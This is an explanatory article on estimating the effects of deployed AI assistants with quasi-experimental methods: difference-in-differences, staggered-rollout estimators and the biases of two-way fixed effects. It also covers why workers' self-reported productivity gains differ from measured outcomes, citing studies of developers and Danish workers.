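# Measuring Whether Deployed AI Assistants Improve Outcomes with Quasi-Experimental Designs

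## What counts as an improvement and what it is compared with

A quasi-experiment estimates the effect of a change from differences in who received it, or when, that researchers did not randomise. Economists and public health researchers have used quasi-experiments for well over a century to judge laws, medicines and public programmes, and more recently to judge AI assistants. These assistants are work tools built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. Some are chat windows and others are agents that complete whole tasks. Hospitals, call centres, software firms and governments have adopted them, often without planning any measurement, and then asked what the tools changed.

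*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such buyer, an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) merged per engineer per month. It paid for two coding assistants, Cursor and Claude Code, and put no limit on their use. Between early 2025 and April 2026 the average active developer went from 21.2 merged pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. A manager would want to know how much of that rise came from the assistants.

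That depends on a number nobody recorded: how many pull requests the same developers would have written in April 2026 had they never used an assistant. Researchers call this the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the assistant. The effect is the gap between the counterfactual and what did happen. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for applied researchers, give each person or place two potential results, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Nobody ever observes both for the same person at the same time. Most studies of this kind aim at the average effect on the treated,

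E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated],

where E stands for an average and the upright bar means "among those who are". The average covers only the people who got the tool. A company that hands the assistant to its most enthusiastic team can learn what the assistant did for that team, and perhaps very little about how everyone else would fare.

Using last year's figure for the missing number is quickest, but it assumes that nothing else changed output in the meantime. At the software company, plenty of other things did. The target put pressure on every engineer, including those who never used an assistant, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and the codebase grew from some 500 repositories to more than 1,000. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier months and with colleagues in the same month, their preferred estimate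 of the gain was 1.46 times. That figure could be too low or too high. Comparing people only within the same month excludes any benefit of AI that reached everybody at once, so 1.46 would be too low if there was such a benefit, but stricter choices about who may serve as a comparison gave smaller gains.

The other shortcut is to compare people who use the assistant with people who don't, which fails because people choose whether to use it. At the software company, the early adopters were ahead by nearly two standard deviations before they adopted. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the middle to the top two or three per cent. Comparing those developers with non-users would make their earlier lead look like an effect of the assistant. The same problem arises outside programming. On the online retail platform in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), the 6.1% of users who had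 taken up the built-in assistant by July 2025 spent more than twice as many minutes logged in as the others. Some of that difference may be due to exposure, since people who spend more time on the site have more chances to see the button that opens the assistant. Researchers call this problem selection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that, because of it, AI use and better performance can occur together in an organisation without one having caused the other.

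### Subtracting one change from another

Difference-in-differences combines the before-and-after comparison with the comparison between users and non-users, which cancels much of the bias in each. For example, two customer support teams might each resolve 10 tickets an hour before one of them gets an assistant in March. By June, that team resolves 14 an hour and the other resolves 12. The first team improved by 4 and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 2 tickets an hour. The first team would probably have gained the other 2 without the assistant, perhaps because customers had easier questions that season.

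Comparing the teams in June alone would also have given 2, but only because both happened to begin at 10. If the second team were weaker and went from 8 to 10, the June comparison would give 4, because it would include the first team's existing two-ticket lead. Difference-in-differences would still give (14 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 2. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis reasoned along these lines in the 1840s, and Baker and colleagues describe the method as the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today.

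Everything rests on an assumption called parallel trends: without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. In symbols,

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | treated] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | untreated].

For the two teams, this means the first would have gone from 10 to 12 on its own. The groups' levels may differ by any amount. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) restates the assumption in terms of the gap between the groups, which would have stayed the same size.

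The assumption that the two teams would have changed alike without the assistant can't be checked directly. Suppose the first team also inherited an easier queue in March and would have reached 13 without any help. The true effect is then 1, but every recorded number is the same as before, so the estimate is still 2. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable for this reason. Researchers instead look at earlier months. If the two teams rose and fell together for a year before March, it is easier to believe they would have continued to do so. But a developer who starts using AI and splitting work into smaller pull requests in the same month will have a flat history followed by a jump, and He and colleagues acknowledge that checking earlier months can't detect this. They tested for splitting separately and found that the typical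 pull request had instead grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The parallel-trends assumption also depends on the units. A rise from 8 to 10 tickets is an increase of two tickets, or 25%. If the trends are parallel in tickets, the first team would have reached 12 and the effect is 2. If they are parallel in percentages, it would have reached 12.5 and the effect is 1.5. The two assumptions cannot both be true when the groups start at different levels. He and colleagues use logarithms of pull request counts, so they assume parallel proportional changes.

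Two further conditions usually get less attention. First, nobody should change their behaviour in advance. If the support team hears in February that an assistant is coming and puts off its hard tickets, the "before" figure already reflects the announcement, and Baker and colleagues would date the treatment from then. Second, one group's assistant must not affect the other group. If the first team passes its AI-drafted replies to the second, the second team improves too and the estimate shrinks, even though the assistant's total benefit has grown.

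These calculations all need a "before" figure. In its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, the UK government asks evaluators to think about baselines while they are still designing the deployment, since afterwards the old way of working may have left no record. If an assistant lets staff do something they never did before, there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

### What is being measured

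Even with a sound comparison, "the effect of the assistant" can refer to several quantities, which often differ by more than the statistical error.

The effect of offering an assistant is different from the effect of using it. At the software company, 113 of the 564 developers in the main sample used neither coding tool, according to usage logs, although both were free to them. By spring 2026 only 36 were still working without AI. Suppose a firm offers an assistant to 100 people, 60 use it, and each user closes 5 more tickets a day. The average effect of the offer is 3 tickets per person, and the average effect of use is 5. A finance director paying for 100 licences needs the 3. A team leader deciding whether to press a reluctant colleague to use the assistant is closer to needing the 5, but that number describes people who chose to use it, and the reluctant colleague may gain less. Dividing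 3 by 0.6 gives the effect of use only if the offer had no effect on the 40 who ignored it, which a firm cannot assume if it raised everyone's targets at the same time.

The speed-up from an AI assistant can differ from the gain in value because people change what they work on. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but does not matter much to the project. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and finishes ten analyses at four hours each. An assistant cuts the time for an analysis to three hours and the time for a dashboard from ten hours to one. Dashboards weren't worth making at ten hours each, but now the analyst makes four a week, each worth half an analysis, and spends the other 36 hours on twelve analyses. That week's work would have taken 88 hours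 without the assistant, so the analyst is 2.2 times as fast on the new mix of tasks. On the old tasks, the analyst is 1.33 times as fast, taking 30 hours instead of 40. The value of the week's work rises from ten analyses to the equivalent of fourteen, which is 1.4 times as much.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) shows that this ordering holds generally under some simplifying assumptions: the gain on old tasks is the smallest, the gain on new tasks is the largest, and the gain in value lies between them. The same result holds for price indices, where the measured fall in the cost of living depends on whether one prices last year's shopping basket or this year's. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value ran from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question.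 People often misjudge such gains, so the levels deserve suspicion, but their order is as expected. Another estimate, by METR (2026), used records of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent and put the time savings on assisted tasks at between 1.5 and 13 times. The researcher who made the estimate believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

Output is what people produce, and an outcome is the result it was meant to serve. A closed ticket is output, while a customer not writing back the next day with the same problem is closer to an outcome. Pull requests are also output, and when a company makes them its target, people may produce them for their own sake. He et al. looked for this and mostly did not find it. The added work leaned towards new features and bug fixes, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. However, the number of pull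 requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which the company's chosen metric could not capture. The researchers state that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished. Kwa (2026) makes a similar point about the AI company Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean that research also increased eightfold.

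### What randomising buys, and why it is rare

A randomised trial assigns the assistant to people or tasks by chance. Both groups then have roughly equal shares of keen and reluctant people, and of people who differ in ways nobody measured. The group without the assistant provides the counterfactual, with no assumption about trends. Randomisation solves the problem of selection, and also the problem of other things changing, since they change for both groups. It does not fix a poor outcome measure, so even a perfect trial that counts closed tickets estimates only the effect on closed tickets.

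Evaluators can randomise more than which staff get the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising the date on which people get access or, where everyone already has it, randomising who receives training and encouragement to use it. The second option reflects the difference between access and use, since everyone has access and the encouragement is meant to change how much they use the tool.

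Measured gains also depend on where the study takes place. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI and found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments in real workplaces, and generally lower gains in natural experiments. They interpret the decline as a sign that the tools are hard to fit into actual organisations. Part of it may also reflect the difference between old tasks, new tasks and whole jobs, since a laboratory trial tends to measure one well-defined task and a natural experiment tends to cover everything a worker does. A firm that bases its forecast on a laboratory trial will probably overestimate its gains.

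Whole firms, hospitals and countries seldom randomise, mostly for practical reasons. Software can go live across an organisation in days, which leaves little time to plan a trial, and evaluators often arrive after everyone has the tool. An executive who has publicly promised to double output is unlikely to want to withhold the tool from half the engineers. In a hospital, withholding a tool that might help patients raises an ethical question, and clinicians who share a ward also share habits. People in the control group can also open a chatbot in another window. Some people will not take part at all. A growing share of the open-source developers whom METR (2026) paid $50 an hour did not want to do half their work without AI. A study of one firm or country as a whole has only one unit, which cannot be randomly split into treatment and control groups.

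Researchers then look for something else that determined who had the assistant, preferably something unrelated to how well those people were about to do. In a staggered rollout, groups get the assistant at different dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison, though several start dates need more careful arithmetic than the two support teams did. In a natural experiment, an outside event or rule, such as a ban, a contract date or an eligibility cut-off, gives access to some people and denies it to similar people. If everybody gets the assistant at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend past that date and measures how far the outcome departs from it. If only one place gets the assistant, they can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of places without the assistant, with the weights chosen so that the average follows the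 treated place's past. What happens to that average afterwards serves as the counterfactual.

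## Why people's own estimates differ from measured effects

The easiest way to estimate how people would have done without an assistant is to ask them, since they have usually done similar work without one and can compare the two. Firms rely heavily on such self-reports. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked 57 employees of one technology company about their coding assistants in May 2025. About 88% perceived a gain in productivity, and 44 of the 57 put it at 25% or more. The researchers had no records of the employees' work, so nobody can tell whether those 44 estimates were right.

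### A trial that measured both belief and speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recorded both developers' own estimates of AI's effect and the measured effect. METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

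Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of about two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because they had listed the tasks before the coin flips, access to AI could not affect which tasks they took on.

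Becker and colleagues estimated the effect on time from the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed it and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1. The forecast is there to correct for luck, since the coin happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI side. Raw averages made those tasks 34% longer, and the equation brings this down to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

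The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts who were given a description of the study were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

The developers misjudged how much difference AI made, although they recorded their time accurately and predicted fairly well which tasks would be long. They logged their own hours, which the researchers checked against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the logged times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

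The 19% figure comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well, and its interval nearly reaches zero. Other settings gave the opposite result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that every later study of a broader population reported a lower figure. Becker and colleagues found signs that their developers lost more time on tasks they already knew well, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. Both problems should shrink as models improve, so the 19% is a poor guide to assistants in late 2026. METR has tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work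 without AI. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened is the more lasting result.

### Asking about speed and asking about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, then asked three questions about value, defined as whatever the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced unaided. The median estimated gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value.

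METR expected this order, because people asked how much faster they work will probably think of the tasks they do now, including ones like the analyst's dashboards that AI made cheap. In METR's notation, each task j takes t⁰ hours without AI and t¹ hours with it, and a person does x⁰ of it before AI arrives and x¹ of it afterwards. METR then distinguishes two speed gains, each summed over all tasks:

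gain on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

gain on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

The two formulas differ only in which task list they use, the one from before AI or the one from after. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours, the gain on the new list is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. The academic can truthfully report being almost four times as fast even though the research goes no faster. Because this can happen so easily, METR was surprised that the gap between the speed and value answers was not larger.

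Someone who says they would have produced half the value without AI should also say that last month's work would have taken them two months, but the answers to those two questions in METR's survey differed noticeably. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and roughly 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200. People who finish a long questionnaire about AI may well have unusual views on it.

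METR's own staff gave the lowest answers to the value questions of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. But staff may also have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps less. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, AI agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value.

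Respondents also estimated their past gains, and their median estimate for March 2025 was a value gain of 1.3 times. This is about what the developers in the trial had forecast, since a 24% cut in time makes a person 1/0.76, or 1.3, times as fast. March 2025 falls in the middle of the trial, which found a slowdown. The respondents did other work and may really have gained, so the trial doesn't prove them wrong, but it does mean that a plausible estimate from memory is weak evidence.

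### Self-reports beside administrative and activity records

Two Scandinavian studies compared people's own reports with records kept by others. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) followed developers at NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public-sector organisation, where 100 developers volunteered for a Copilot licence in September 2023. It covered 26,317 commits (saved sets of code changes) from 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users over two years, half before Copilot arrived and half after. In spring 2024, the users rated the change in their productivity on a five-point scale from a major decrease to a major increase.

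Copilot users committed code more than twice as often as non-users. If the records began in September 2023, this gap would look like an effect of Copilot, but it was also there the year before. After Copilot arrived, users went from adding 188 lines of code a week to 200, while non-users went from 80 to 70. Difference-in-differences on those averages gives 12 − (−10) = 22 lines a week, compared with the 108-line lead that users already had. Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the users' activity.

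Users' own ratings were only weakly correlated with the change in their weekly commits (r = 0.17, p = 0.41). If there were no true link, a correlation at least that strong would still appear by chance about four times in ten. None of the 25 users reported a decrease in productivity, although many were committing less than before. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, and the records covered only public code. The results therefore don't rule out a relationship between ratings and output, but in this group a manager could not have guessed from the ratings whose output had risen.

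The second study is much larger. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the late-2024 round. The economists linked each person's answers to their monthly earnings and hours in government registers, up to December 2024. They then used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

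Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT. After accounting for them, the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. This held even for people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. The method could detect differences, since it showed users moving into new occupations more often than non-users.

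The Danish workers' reported time savings may be real even though their earnings did not measurably change, because earnings are a better check on whether saved time raised pay than on whether time was saved. The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, and estimated that only 3–7% of productivity gains reached workers as higher earnings. Together, these figures imply a rise in pay of at most 0.2%, far too small to detect in a study with a 2% margin. Hours need not have fallen either, because 85% of users said they had moved the time they saved to other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that people may overestimate the benefits, but doubt that this is the whole explanation because the workers' own accounts agree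 with the registers on pay, with most saying that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

### Where the gap could come from

For surveys, the explanation with the most support is that people base their estimates on work they would not otherwise have done. METR built its questions around this explanation. It fits the gap between people's answers about speed and about value, and it fits the Danish data, in which workers who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report taking on new tasks. Even without new tasks, people can overestimate the overall gain if AI speeds up only some of their work. METR gives an example in which a fivefold saving applies to about 11% of the work. A respondent thinking of the assisted tasks would say "five times", but under a standard assumption about how people trade one task off against another, total output rises by roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or about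 17%.

This cannot explain the 2025 trial, where the developers had fixed the tasks in advance. They could still have done each task more thoroughly with AI, and then compared their time with how long that larger job would have taken without it. There is some sign of this, since they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, although a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But the developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks lost less time than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if bigger tasks caused the slowdown.

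For the trial, a better explanation may be that people find it hard to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. Nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so a developer who has just spent two hours with an assistant can only guess how long the task would otherwise have taken. That guess may come mostly from expectation. The developers' estimate barely moved over the study, from 24% to 20%, as though they had learned little from the experience. The experts, who had done none of the work, were even further off in the same direction, so the error cannot come entirely from how it feels to use the tools. Stray and colleagues suggest something similar for Norway, where looking forward to a tool may have been enough to create a sense of improvement. The mismatched answers to METR's value questions also suggest that people find the comparison difficult. All of this evidence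 is indirect, because none of these researchers deliberately raised or lowered people's expectations to see whether their estimates changed.

People may also mistake ease for speed, and there is reasonably good evidence that work with an assistant feels easier. One Norwegian developer said that routine code and syntax searches took less time and that the day flowed better. In *Copilot's Island of Joy*, a survey of 115 people at a large Norwegian public organisation, Copilot users reported significantly more focus on engaging tasks than non-users did. US workers surveyed by Rethink Priorities put their gain at about 1.22 times, and Rethink Priorities attributes part of the perceived usefulness to lower mental effort. Clinicians report similar relief from AI note-taking.

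It is less clear whether people report ease when asked about speed. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites earlier research in which the share of Copilot's suggestions that developers accepted correlated more strongly with feeling productive than any other usage measure. That fits the idea, since each accepted suggestion saves a little typing, but it would also fit if the suggestions really did help. Developers' comments in METR's trial were mixed, with one finding the work less effortful and another noticing no difference. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers got something of value from it, and doubt that miscalculation alone explains it. If so, some developers may have accepted slower work because it was more comfortable, although that would not by itself cause them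 to misjudge the time.

Unnoticed waiting is the explanation with the least support. The researchers labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds in a sample of recordings. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. On the 119-minute task above, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing, while the gap between the believed and actual effect was 39 minutes. Developers also spent somewhat more time idle when AI was allowed. Nobody asked them to estimate their waiting time, so there is no evidence that they failed to notice it. Even if they had overlooked all of it, that would explain only a small part of the error.

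### Why surveys remain useful

Self-reports are still useful, and METR recommends them even though its research has done more than most to discredit them. A survey costs little and can reach people in many jobs within weeks. A trial is slow and expensive, and it becomes more expensive as AI improves, because participants have to do increasingly laborious work by hand on the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Surveys can also cover things that a trial of task times leaves out, such as whether AI made possible a project that nobody would otherwise have started.

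Records can also be wrong, so when a survey and a log disagree, the log isn't necessarily right. A commit count leaves out the web searches a developer no longer has to make and the time spent understanding a problem before writing anything. Records can also overstate time savings. When METR estimated time savings from its staff's sessions with a coding agent, the researcher called the result a soft upper bound because the sessions covered only the tasks people had chosen to give to AI. Survey answers about speed run high for the same reason.

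Nobody yet knows how large the gap between people's estimates and measured effects usually is. As far as METR is aware, only its 2025 trial has compared survey answers with field-experiment results for the same people on the same measure. The Norwegian and Danish researchers instead compared people's impressions with commits and pay, respectively. Comparing surveys with trials across different studies doesn't settle the question, because the most relevant trials mostly date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, when the assistants were much better. Some of the apparent exaggeration could be real improvement in the assistants. A firm that subtracts 40 percentage points from its staff's estimates would be relying on METR's trial of 16 developers using one generation of tools.

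For surveys inside AI companies, where staff regularly estimate their own speed-up, METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff. Developers in the trial accurately recorded how long each task took and were wrong only about how AI had changed that time. An employer could therefore also ask staff to record the time each task takes, and estimate the assistant's effect by comparing people who have it with people who don't have it yet.

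## How a staggered rollout is turned into an estimate

Many organisations create the conditions for a comparison without planning to. Licences and training reach departments one after another, so for a time some people have the assistant while others are still waiting for it. The earlier example needed only one subtraction because only one of the two support teams ever started using the assistant. With five or ten start dates the arithmetic hardly changes, but the analyst has to decide which teams to compare with which, and for decades economists' standard method handled this badly.

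### From start dates to a single number

The analyst first records when each person started using AI. He et al. took this from tool logs, counting a developer as using AI in any month with at least one accepted line from Cursor or any activity in Claude Code. They then aligned developers by their first month of use. Aligning them by the date of the chief technology officer's email would have mixed people who had used AI for months with people who had not begun, which would have made a sudden jump look gradual.

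People choose when they first use the tool, though, and may start because they have just been given a suitable project. The date the firm gave them access is usually safer, if the firm recorded it. With either date, most methods assume that people who start treatment stay treated. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, state this as a formal condition, and a developer who tries the tool in March and drops it in April violates it. Researchers usually handle this by counting everyone as treated from their start date onwards, so the result describes the effect of having started.

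Everyone who started in the same month then forms a group, which the analyst labels with that month, g. Callaway and Sant'Anna build everything from the effect on one group in one month, which they call the group-time average treatment effect:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | G = g].

This is the average effect in month t on the people who started in month g, such as the effect in June on the March group. The estimate is a difference-in-differences, with the month before the group's start as the baseline:

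The estimated effect in month t for group g, the group that first gets the assistant in month g, is (group g in month t − group g in month g − 1) − (controls in month t − controls in month g − 1), where each term is an average outcome.

If the March group went from 10 tickets an hour in February to 15 in June, and the controls went from 9 to 11, the effect in June is 5 − 2 = 3 tickets.

The controls are people who never get the assistant or have not got it by month t. As *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) points out, this pool shrinks as more groups get the assistant. If every group eventually gets it, no controls remain once the last group starts. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) drops those final months. It also drops anyone already treated when the records begin, because they have no pre-treatment data and cannot serve as controls.

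A year-long rollout with six start dates can produce dozens of these effects, and the analyst averages them in different ways depending on the question. Weighting each effect by the number of people it covers gives the average effect on the treated. Averaging by length of use shows whether the gains grow as people learn. Averaging by start group shows whether the departments that started first, perhaps because they expected to benefit most, gained more than the others.

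### How the usual regression goes wrong

Researchers long skipped these steps and ran a single regression, known as two-way fixed effects:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + τDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Yᵢₜ is the output of person or team i in month t, αᵢ is their usual output, βₜ is the shift in output that everyone shares in month t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 if they have the assistant that month and 0 if not. The coefficient τ is meant to capture the assistant's effect, and ε is everything else. When one group starts on one date and another never starts, τ equals the difference-in-differences from the two support teams.

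With two start dates it can fail completely. Suppose two teams would each have gone on resolving 10 tickets an hour without an assistant:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (starts in month 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Team B (starts in month 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The assistant adds 2 tickets for team A in month 2 and 6 in month 3, and it adds 2 for team B in month 3. All three effects are positive and average 3.3, but the regression estimate is exactly 0.

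*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. This table contains two such comparisons, with equal weight. Between months 1 and 2, team A starts using the assistant while team B waits, which gives (12 − 10) − (10 − 10) = +2. Between months 2 and 3, team B starts, and team A is the control even though it already has the assistant. This gives (12 − 10) − (16 − 12) = −2, because the regression subtracts team A's growing benefit as if it were a trend that team B would have shared. The two comparisons average to 0, which is the regression's estimate.

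Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons with an already-treated group "forbidden". For exactly this layout they prove that the regression estimates

τ = A₂ + ½B₃ − ½A₃,

where A₂ is the effect on team A in month 2, and so on. Here that is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The better team A does in month 3, the worse the assistant looks. If team A had reached 20 tickets, the regression would have returned −2.

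The minus sign comes from how a regression holds team and month constant. It uses team and month to predict how treated each team should be in each month. Team A has the assistant in two of the three months, everybody has it in month 3, and half of all team-months are treated, so the prediction for team A in month 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value is 1, so team A counts as less treated than expected in the month when it benefits most, and its large gain pulls the estimate down.

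None of this happens if the effect stays the same. If team A had stayed at 12 in month 3, both comparisons and the regression would have given +2. Goodman-Bacon concludes that a causal reading requires both parallel trends and effects that stay constant over time. Constant effects are hard to believe for AI assistants, because people get better at using them and the models behind them change, sometimes during a study.

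Adding a team that never gets the assistant partly corrects the estimate. If this team, C, stays at 10 throughout, the regression returns 2. The sign is now right, but team A's gain of 6 gets zero weight, so the estimate is still well below 3.3. Borusyak and colleagues show that negative weights disappear with enough never-treated teams or enough months before the first team starts, but warn that the remaining weights can still be very uneven.

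A similar error can arise when everyone starts on the same day but some use the assistant more than others, as *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) shows with a numerical example. In an AI version of that example, heavy users spend two hours a day with the assistant and gain 2 tickets, while light users spend one hour and gain 3. Comparing the two groups gives 2 − 3 = −1, so an analyst could conclude that more use lowers output, although both groups gained.

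### Using only people who are still waiting

The group-by-group method avoids the problem because it never uses an already-treated team as a control. For the table, it gives +2 for team A in month 2 and no later estimates, because no untreated team is left by month 3. With team C included, it recovers all three effects (2, 6 and 2) and their average of 3.3. In their main results, Callaway and Sant'Anna use people who never get the treatment as controls, and they use people not yet treated when everyone eventually gets it.

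Borusyak and colleagues get the same result by imputation, which means filling in the missing counterfactual for each person. They fit the regression without the treatment term, using only the months in which people did not have the treatment. They use the fitted values to predict what each treated person would have produced without the treatment in each later month, subtract that prediction from what the person did produce, and average the differences. With team C in the data, the prediction is always 10.

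On real data the two methods can disagree, largely because they use different baselines. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure change from the single month before a group's start, while imputation uses every earlier month. The extra history makes imputation more precise. When Borusyak and colleagues re-estimated how much of their tax rebates American households spent, the confidence intervals from other robust methods were 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as theirs. But imputation then needs the parallel-trends assumption to hold over the whole history. If two departments' outcomes were diverging a year before the rollout but had since moved in parallel, the older months would bias the imputation estimate, and the single-month baseline would be the better choice.

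Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and check how often the choice of method changes the result. Switching from the usual regression to group-by-group averaging reversed the sign in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation reversed it in 12.0%. Much of that was noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4%. The newer methods are also less precise, with standard errors on average 40% larger for averaging and 9% larger for imputation.

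Those figures are reassuring, but a company's AI rollout looks more like the business studies that *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) examined with the same procedure. The sign of the estimate reversed in 25.1% of comparisons for averaging and 18.0% for imputation. The disagreements clustered in data where units come and go and in designs where every unit is eventually treated. A firm with normal staff turnover that plans to give everyone a licence has both features. The comparisons come from only about 30 papers, and leaving out one can change the results considerably. Still, software for the alternatives is free, so a firm has little reason to rely on the old regression alone.

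### Event studies and what a flat history can't rule out

An event study reports a separate estimate for each month before and after a group's start date. The analyst counts months from each group's start, so month 0 is March for the March group and June for the June group. The analyst then averages the group-time effects with the same count. A graph of these averages shows whether a gain appeared at once, grew or faded.

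The right-hand end of the graph needs careful interpretation, because only the early groups have used the assistant for long. In the example with team C, the estimate for month 0 is 2, averaged over teams A and B, and the estimate for the following month is 6, from team A alone. The increase could mean that gains triple with practice, or that team A is better suited to the tool. Borusyak and colleagues suggest a balanced version of the graph, which follows the same people at every point.

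The left-hand side of the graph tests the parallel-trends assumption. The assistant should have no effect before anyone has it, so estimates that drift away from zero in that period suggest that the groups were already on different paths. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their test to American minimum-wage increases, it rejected parallel trends even after they compared only places with similar characteristics, and they told readers to treat their estimates with care.

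Two technical problems can make the test misleading. If the analyst builds the graph with the old type of regression, the estimates for earlier months can include effects from later ones, as Sun and Abraham showed in 2021, so a real gain can produce a false pre-trend or hide a true one. Borusyak and colleagues avoid this by testing only on untreated months. The second problem is that among 24 monthly estimates with ordinary 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true value by chance. Callaway and Sant'Anna therefore compute wider bands that cover the entire path with 95% probability.

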